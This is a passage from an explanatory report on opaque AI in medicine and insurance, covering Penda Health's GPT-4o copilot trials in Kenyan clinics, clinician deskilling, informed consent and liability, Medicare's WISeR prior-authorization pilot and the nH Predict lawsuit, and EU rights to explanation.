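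The quality of the advice can reverse a result even when people respond in exactly the same way. Compared with a diagnosis alone, written reasons gave lay people an extra 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost them an extra 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the average advantage of written reasons is

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

At the 83% accuracy in the experiment, this gives written reasons an advantage of 2.9 points. The advantage falls to zero when the AI is right about 58% of the time, and at 50% the reasons do slightly more harm than good. An experimenter who plants errors in half the cases will therefore tend to find more harm than one who uses a model's natural error rate. The formula assumes that people do not become warier as errors become more common. It also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm, which makes the reasons look safer than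 they are.

In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 4.4 points from a standard prediction and lost 9.1 from a biased one. By the same arithmetic, AI would help them on balance if fewer than about a third of its predictions were biased. Without heat maps, the limit would be about a fifth. These estimates are uncertain because the experiment could not establish that the maps helped.

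Current models make fewer mistakes than the models in most of these experiments, so following their recommendations gives better results on average. But making fewer mistakes does not make the remaining ones easier to spot, and a doctor who rarely sees a mistake has less reason to check for one.

The timing of a suggestion has a similar double effect. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed their own hypotheses, but made little difference afterward. Both this finding and the advice to let doctors decide first can be right, because an early suggestion has more influence, which helps when it is correct and does harm when it is wrong. A hospital could lose accuracy by showing suggestions late if its model is much more accurate than its doctors, but would have good reason to make the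 doctors answer first if they are usually better than the model.

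## What happened when copilots were used in clinics

Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a copilot called AI Consult during thousands of ordinary visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to ask about a difficult case. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that is opaque to the officers because it is both secret and complex.

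### How AI Consult checks a visit

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. They also found that clinicians often skipped it when a case seemed familiar. Confident clinicians also make mistakes, so Penda built a second version that checks every visit automatically.

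*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how the copilot works. Suppose a clinical officer is seeing a child with a fever. When she types the main complaint into the electronic record and moves to the next box, the software sends GPT-4o everything she has entered so far, with instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines. The reply takes less than three seconds on average. The software repeats the check after she fills in her examination notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines, so the model comments on decisions she has already written down.

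Each reply contains a colour, a reason for the colour and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, and she sees a bell that she can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, and she must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing. She can then keep her decision, but if she changes it, the software checks again.

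Penda's team balanced missed errors against false alarms by giving the model written examples of what should count as red, yellow or green. Missing vital signs counted as red. In early tests, the model also gave so many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians might have begun to ignore the alerts, so the team relaxed the standard for patient history.

### Fewer errors in the notes

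Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the copilot, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666. In the main part of the study, from March onwards, they found fewer errors of every kind in the copilot group:

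| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits with the copilot per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Clinicians with the copilot still made what the raters considered a treatment error in roughly half of their visits.

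OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and write it up, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Blinding the raters limited how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected individual ratings. But when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

The raters also saw the notes rather than the patients. Clinicians with the copilot wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than four in ten. Of those reached, 3.8% in the copilot group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

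### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested whether the copilot improved patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the second version, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

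The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which events counted as treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the copilot group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the copilot (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) ranges from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

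The trial did not rule out a benefit either. It was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but that is a large effect to expect when 98% of patients do well without the copilot. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the copilot, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Harm was too rare to compare precisely. Fourteen patients in the copilot group and 17 in the control group were hospitalized or died, and the reviewers linked none of the serious events to the copilot.

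Experts again rated the notes higher when clinicians had the copilot. Among the 2,000 visits they reviewed, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 68% for the completeness of the notes and 71% for the treatment plan. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been only in what was written. The copilot made no detectable difference to how often feverish patients got antibiotics, or to whether those prescriptions were correct. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

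### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, with an odds ratio of 1.08, while the adjusted ratio favours the copilot. Both can be correct, because the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. In an invented example, treatment fails more often at clinic A, perhaps because its patients are sicker, and most of the copilot group's patients go there:

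| | With the copilot | Without the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 18 of 1,200 (1.5%) |

The copilot group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures.

Agweyu and colleagues used a model that allows for such differences. If p is a patient's probability of treatment failure, it has roughly the form

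log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × copilot + clinic + officer

Here "copilot" is 1 for patients in the copilot group and 0 for the rest. The last two terms let the failure rate vary by clinic and by clinical officer. The adjusted odds ratio, e^b₁, estimates the effect of the copilot for patients at similar clinics with similar officers.

The trial's two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 copilot patients and 401 control patients, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The estimated effect favoured the copilot at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's estimate was very uncertain. The uneven numbers are therefore a likely reason for the reversal. Differences between individual officers could also contribute, since one officer with many patients and many failures can shift a raw percentage.

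The adjusted ratio is the better estimate of the copilot's effect, but it depends on the statistical model, and fewer than 200 failures is a small number to spread across 16 clinics and 103 officers.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

A copilot that only comments on decisions cannot help unless clinicians act on its comments. Agweyu and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 of the model's red alerts from the trial. The experts rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow the remaining 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

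That last figure includes alerts that clinicians followed at least in part, as well as any they wrongly rejected. The experts found 716 responses unjustified. Even if all 232 rejections were among them, the other 484 came from clinicians who had followed the alert fully or partly. No more than 195 of those responses can have followed the alert fully, so at least 289 followed it only partly. A clinician might, for example, stop an unnecessary antibiotic but not order the test that the alert also recommended.

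Clinicians also rejected good advice. The experts rated only 82 of the alerts as neutral or unsafe, so they considered at least 150 of the 232 rejected alerts safe and appropriate. However, the experts judged from the record, and clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down.

None of this establishes that clinicians rejected alerts because they could not see how GPT-4o worked. Every alert came with a written reason that the clinician could check against the patient, and the model was just as opaque for the alerts they followed as for those they rejected.

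There were also more ordinary obstacles. Korom and colleagues found that in the first month of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both for clinicians with the copilot and for those without it. For the group without it, the software ran the checks and recorded the results but displayed nothing. The system often replied too late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicines, when changing the prescription was awkward. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage of the study, and investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

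Penda then made the software faster, asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, and had respected colleagues coach them. It also told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the copilot group and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. Clinicians acted on far more of the advice, although GPT-4o was no easier to understand. Some may have acted on alerts to improve their ranking, and doing so would help patients only when the alerts were right.

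Clinicians who doubted the advice often had specific complaints about its content. Obong'o and colleagues interviewed staff about the first version, and some said it recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya or departed from national guidelines on treating dehydration. It once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. A clinician can spot such mistakes without knowing how the model works.

Spotting a mistake in the medical reasoning may be harder. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians used the first version of the system. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of those (58%) the final note reflected the advice fully or partly. By contrast, in 547 visits the first draft of the note contained a risk to the patient, and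 the model's advice led the clinician to remove or reduce it in only 118 of those (22%).

Taken at face value, the results show that clinicians were more likely to act on bad advice than on good advice, but they probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers re-examined the advice that reviewers had called a major safety concern and found that much of it only endorsed a test or treatment the clinician had already chosen. The clinician's own mistake then stayed in the notes and was counted as harmful advice that she had adopted. Agreeing with bad advice takes no effort if it matches what she has already written, while good advice often requires her to change her mind. She would therefore follow bad advice more often even if she trusted both kinds equally.

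### More confidence and less time

Two other studies measured how copilots affect clinicians' confidence, using written cases rather than real patients. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 doctors, nurses and trainees at three Chinese hospital sites used AICare. It estimates the risk of death within a year for people on long-term dialysis, and the risk of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. It charts how the patient's risk has changed from visit to visit, ranks the measurements by importance, and provides a summary written by a language model. A neural network estimates the risk and assigns the weights used as importance scores, although the developers call AICare interpretable.

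Each participant assessed five past patients using AICare and five using an ordinary digital record. With AICare, they were more confident and found the work less demanding. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital, who were right in 29 of 40 assessments with AICare (72.5%) and 25 of 40 without it (62.5%). With so few assessments, chance could easily produce this difference, so the study cannot establish whether AICare improved accuracy. AICare's explanations may have made clinicians more confident without making them more accurate, and the clinicians could not have detected this from their own sense of how well they were doing.

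A larger trial tested Prof. Valmed, a copilot that can legally be sold for medical use in Europe. The trial aimed to find out whether the software helps physicians identify rheumatic diseases better than conventional tools do (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*). Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues published the results in 2026. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three rare diseases from published case reports.

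The copilot saved physicians time but did not make them more accurate than their normal resources did. Physicians with the copilot took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those without it. The copilot group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% in the other group. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds that the two groups had started at 22.2% and 23.3% before they consulted anything, so both kinds of help improved accuracy by about the same amount.

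Prof. Valmed's first choice was also right only 33.3% of the time, so physicians had little to gain from following it more closely. The copilot may have been more useful for suggesting possible diagnoses. The right diagnosis was among the physicians' top three in 49.2% of cases with the copilot and 39.2% without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

Among physicians with the copilot, average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so their overconfidence grew from about 17 percentage points to about 24. Confidence also rose in the group with conventional resources, and did not differ significantly between the two groups. Looking something up may therefore make doctors too sure of themselves whether or not the source is a black box.

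The saving of nearly two minutes per written case may not carry over to visits with patients. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, the typical visit was longer with the copilot (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), partly because clinicians spent time responding to alerts. In the later trial, the typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

### Whether long use wears away skill

Both studies of the second version of AI Consult lasted about three months, too short to show how years of copilot use affect clinicians. In the trial report, Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance could erode clinicians' skills, citing a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

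During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced the software and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

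The fall is large enough to matter, but the study was observational and does not establish that AI caused it. The patients whom doctors examined without AI after the centres introduced it may have differed from the earlier ones. Critics pointed out that the centres were doing many more colonoscopies in total by then, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. A few months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but paid less attention once they were used to the software pointing things out.

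Evidence from Penda suggests instead that clinicians learned from the copilot. Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which the model's first check of any part of the notes produced a red alert. Over the study, this share fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the copilot and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. The researchers concluded that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the model pointed them out. Some of that learning may have been about what triggers an alert, such as a missing temperature, rather than about medicine. The clinicians also still had the copilot, so the result does not show how they would perform without it. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence, and note that there is little research on what happens after such a tool is withdrawn.

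The colonoscopy software points to a spot while the doctor is still looking, so she gets less practice at searching unaided. AI Consult instead waits until the clinician has entered her own diagnosis or prescription, so she still has to decide first, though she might decide less carefully if she expects the software to catch her mistakes.

Loss of skill is especially dangerous when nobody can see how the model reaches its advice. A nurse who has forgotten what a normal breathing rate is can still check a NEWS2 score by looking at the chart. A clinician with an opaque copilot has to check its advice against her own knowledge of the illness, so the less she knows, the less able she is to spot its mistakes. Suppose a copilot makes 50 serious mistakes a year at a clinic and its clinicians catch 30 of them, so that 20 reach patients. If the clinicians lose skill and catch a fifth fewer, 26 reach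 patients, a 30% rise in harmful errors even though the copilot is as accurate as before.

A clinic could easily miss this change, because its results would look good as long as the copilot was usually right. Experience might not protect staff who stop practising. In the AICare study, the nine senior clinicians whose screens the researchers recorded inspected points on the risk chart about 2.1 times per case, compared with 0.6 times for the three juniors. The groups are small, but the results fit the idea that people who know more about a disease check more of the software's output.

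Penda's software can check a visit and record the alert colours without showing them to the clinician, as it did for the comparison group in 2025. To test for lost skill, Penda could hide the alerts during a random sample of low-risk visits each month and have physicians review the notes to see whether long-term users make more mistakes on their own than they used to.

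## What patients and claimants can learn, refuse and contest

Patients usually encounter an opaque model through someone else, such as a doctor who proposes a treatment or an insurer that refuses to pay for one. To decide whether to accept a treatment, they need to know its possible benefits and harms. If the insurer refuses to pay, they need to know which rule their claim failed and who decided this so that they can contest the refusal.

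### Consent to advice a doctor cannot explain

Doctors must normally get a patient's informed consent before treating him, which means that he agrees after learning what he needs to know to decide. Some ethicists argue that a doctor cannot get informed consent if she is passing on the recommendation of a black-box model. Suppose a copilot recommends surgery over radiotherapy for a man with prostate cancer. The argument runs as follows:

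1. He gives informed consent only if he can weigh the options against his own priorities.
2. To do that, he needs to know why surgery is the recommendation for him.
3. The recommendation comes from the copilot, and nobody can find out the copilot's reasons.
4. His doctor therefore cannot tell him why, so he cannot give informed consent.

The best support for the second premise is that a recommendation can reflect someone else's priorities. If the developers trained the model to predict survival, it will rank the treatments by survival. The man might accept a slightly higher risk of dying in exchange for a lower risk of incontinence. His doctor can list the side effects of each treatment, but she cannot tell him whether or how they affected the copilot's ranking.

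A common objection is that doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, such as lithium for bipolar disorder. Defenders of the argument answer that a psychiatrist can still say lithium suits a particular patient because he has the disorder and the drug has helped others with it. They say a doctor can't explain in that way why a black-box recommendation suits the patient.

This answer also limits the argument to cases where the man's doctor has only the copilot's output to rely on. If she can supply the link herself, from his biopsy and the trials of each treatment, the recommendation becomes her own and the copilot's reasons no longer matter. Even when she has only the output, a desperately ill patient might reasonably accept a treatment because of the model's track record.

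Another reply rejects the second premise, holding that consent requires patients to know the risks, the alternatives and the part AI played, but not the model's inner workings. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) develops the case for disclosing AI's part under American law, with radiology as the main example. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, a leading case on informed consent, the court asked what a reasonable patient would want to know. Courts already treat it as relevant to consent when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere to be read. Rodriguez argues that AI's involvement matters for the same reason, and proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that would require doctors to tell patients when AI stops being a background tool and takes a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision.

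It is hard to decide when AI crosses that line. Software that rules out a tumour clearly does, unlike software that drafts a letter. A program that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans falls between the two, though a patient at the bottom of the list may wait longer for a diagnosis.

The proposed rule would not let patients veto the use of AI or insist on a human-only service. A patient who learned that AI had read his scan could ask for a second opinion or decline the treatment, as he can now.

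Knowing that AI was involved would not tell the man with prostate cancer whose priorities the recommendation reflects. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) suggests telling patients more: what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the other options. One could add what the developers trained the model to predict. The doctor might say, "The software ranks treatments by five-year survival and ignores side effects." She can say this without understanding the calculation, and it addresses the strongest part of the ethicists' argument.

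She could not say this about most copilots built on language models, because they have no such explicit target. She would have to weigh the options with him herself and treat the copilot's ranking as one opinion.

More technical detail would probably not help him. Ankolekar cites research in which too much detail led patients to defer to the doctor, and reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information.

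### How patients react when they learn about the AI

Doctors who disclose their use of AI may lose some of their patients' trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. One version did not mention AI, and the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

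Opacity probably doesn't explain the whole drop in ratings, since even AI for paperwork lowered them. The participants were also judging an invented doctor from an advertisement, and patients who have known their doctor for ten years may react differently.

Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Members of a patient panel at Duke Health slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to human-written ones. Their satisfaction fell a little when they learned that a reply came from AI, though most were still satisfied.

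These results support Rodriguez's claim that reasonable patients care whether AI was involved, but they also show a risk in telling patients only that it was. If patients find a doctor less trustworthy whether the doctor mentions billing software or diagnostic software, they are not adjusting their trust to the danger. Doctors who also say how often the software is wrong give patients a better basis for deciding how much to trust it.

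### Who answers for harm

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice in the United States generally has to prove that the doctor gave worse care than a competent colleague would have, and that this harmed him. The doctor cannot defend herself by saying she could not check the model's reasons. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that doctors are safest from liability when they provide standard care, whatever the AI advises. This gives doctors a legal reason to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, and to ignore unusual advice that might be better.

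Doctors also take a legal risk when they ignore the AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors who were told about a lawsuit were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had missed an abnormality that the AI had found. Information about the AI's error rate weakened this effect. A doctor can therefore be blamed for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice, and an opaque model gives her less information for telling them apart.

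People other than the clinician also make decisions that affect the outcome. A hospital chooses the threshold for a sepsis alert and how many nurses are on duty to respond, and the developer chooses what the model predicts. Blaming only the clinician for the infant's death at Penda, for example, would overlook the unreliable display of red alerts.

Suing the developer is harder, because the patient has to show that the product was defective, and the evidence is inside a model that is secret, complex or both. A new EU product liability directive addresses this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to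 prove.

### Medicare's six-state pilot

Insurers also use opaque models to help decide what to pay for. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Traditional Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over, had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. Under the pilot, it reviews more than a dozen kinds of treatment in advance in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a technology company handles the requests with the help of AI.

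CMS chose treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, that may do little for some patients and have a history of waste or fraud. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which CMS also chose, had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

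In the process described in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a doctor sends the company the patient's records and the reasons for the treatment. The company checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules and should normally reply within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. Software may approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

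Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, went through this process three times, according to BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*. A narrowing of the spine left him in pain whenever he was on his feet, and his doctors planned a procedure that included a steroid injection, which Medicare refused to cover. His doctors sent more documents and got two more refusals. After the third, Magnuson learned that AI was involved. "It's a bot?" he recalled thinking. He offered to pay for the injection himself, which could cost him $600, and had the procedure. When the article appeared, he still did not know whether he would get a bill.

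Magnuson believed that AI had turned him down, but CMS's rules require a clinician to review each refusal. Both accounts could be partly right. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the company responsible for Oklahoma, told BBC Science Focus that its AI "can only be used to say yes". But a reviewer who gets only the requests that the software did not approve may expect to find something wrong with them. If she also sees the software's notes, automation bias could lead her to repeat its mistakes.

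Friese also said that the software was 88% accurate. KFF Health News defines what seems to be the same figure more narrowly, as the share of requests with clinical data supporting approval that the software approves immediately. By that definition, the other 12% of those requests go to a person first, and the figure doesn't measure how often that person denies them.

Some refusals contradicted the patient's file. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspected that AI had invented these details. Friese had not heard of any such cases. A hurried human reviewer could also have made these mistakes.

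CMS itself found serious problems in the first three months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records. According to Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, the first 1,000 or so pages revealed widespread delays and refusals and reports of harm to patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, by Hanson, describes a later batch of letters from CMS to four of the six companies. The company for New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Arizona's had sent no decision letters. Washington's, which handled Magnuson's requests, had sent some that were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals. The companies for New Jersey and Arizona blamed a rushed start and said they had largely fixed the problems. Hanson points out that the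 letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

### What it takes to contest a refusal

When the company refuses a request, the patient can appeal only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim for it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Before treatment, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. The patient therefore has to risk paying the bill to challenge the refusal, and someone who cannot afford to lose $600 may give up a treatment that Medicare should have covered.

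A doctor can skip the request for approval, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so the patient still risks a bill. The patient could also travel elsewhere for treatment. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection. He told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for future treatment.

The way CMS pays the companies makes it important for patients to contest wrong refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a company can earn money for each refusal that meets the agency's conditions. CMS calculates the amount by taking the average cost of the treatment in the region and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The company gets at most one payment per patient for each treatment, however many requests it refuses, and nothing if a resubmission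 or an appeal reverses the refusal. It also bears the cost of handling resubmissions.

These safeguards depend partly on patients and doctors who persist in contesting refusals. If a company wrongly refuses 100 patients, and 20 of them contest the decision and win, the company loses its payment for those 20. It can keep its payment for the other 80 unless CMS's audits catch the mistakes.

Private Medicare Advantage plans have long required prior approval, and people who appeal a refusal often win. Undark (2026), a science magazine, reports that these plans overturned 81% of appealed refusals in 2024. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower.

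The pilot has reduced treatment. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports a study that used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in those states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

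Congress has not decided whether the pilot will continue. Hanson reports that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding for the pilot a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, who had a Medicare Advantage plan from a UnitedHealth company, went into hospital in Wisconsin in May 2022 with a broken leg and ankle. He was having physical therapy in early July. The insurer later stopped covering his care, and appeals on his behalf did not get the care that followed covered. He has since died, and his estate and other patients or their representatives are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used a program called nH Predict, instead of doctors, to refuse care.

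UnitedHealth disputes this. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need in a nursing facility and after going home, and does not make coverage decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the companies denied nearly all the allegations and any liability.

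The judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern the insurance contract, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. On that basis, the patients contend in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid, because their premiums paid for a review that nH Predict replaced. If a court accepts that argument, they could win without proving that the program was inaccurate or even opaque.

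The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how its program works, what the developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company can withhold the program's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines because the judge did not consider them relevant to a contract claim. Documents about goals and staff incentives may be better evidence of who made the decisions than the code.

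The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer introduced both together, the rise does not show how much the program contributed.

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other customers. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

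### Telling opacity from error and policy

Some of the harms that critics often blame on AI in programmes such as WISeR come from the policy of requiring approval in advance and from the way CMS designed it. If CMS replaced WISeR's software with a printed checklist that anyone could read, and kept the rest of the pilot, Curry would still have to make extra trips, patients would still have to risk a bill before they could appeal, and companies would still earn money from refusals.

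If the companies never misread a record, Webb's patient would not have received a refusal that cited numbness he did not have. That harm came from an error that a readable model or a tired nurse could also have made. Even without such errors, a patient whose treatment falls outside Medicare's coverage rules would still be refused, and if he needs the treatment, the rules are at fault.

Opacity also does harm when a doctor cannot find out what to correct in a coverage request. If the decision letter gives no reason, or nobody at the company answers the phone, the doctor has to guess which document is missing while the patient waits. A letter naming the coverage rule that the request failed, and the evidence for that, would solve this problem. The company could write one without being able to explain its neural network, provided that a reviewer had actually applied the rule.

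Opacity also makes errors and bad policies harder to find. Jeff Marr, a health economist at Brown University, called WISeR "a complete black box" because outsiders can learn little about the data, the models or the factors the models use. Independent doctors could estimate the error rate without seeing the models. They would review a random sample of refused requests without being told what the company had decided.

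### What the law lets people obtain

The main European and American rules give different people different things:

| Rule | Who can use it | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | People whose personal data an organisation handles | A copy of their data and, for fully automated decisions, an account of the logic |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People affected by a significant, fully automated decision | Review by a person and a chance to contest the decision |
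| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US device law | Clinicians | The basis of a recommendation, if the software is to escape regulation as a device |
| US rule on health records software | Clinicians and other users | Facts about a model's purpose, training data and testing |

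The rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Most medical AI falls outside them because a clinician formally decides. As Ankolekar notes, the human oversight that should protect a patient can therefore weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. A patient in a European hospital could use Article 15 to get their records, probably including a sepsis score, but would have a weak case for demanding the logic behind it.

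The rules on automated decisions can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a claimant could argue that an insurer's reviewer merely approved the software's decision. The claimant would need evidence of how the reviewers work, such as how often they depart from the software's output.

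In February 2025, the Court set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

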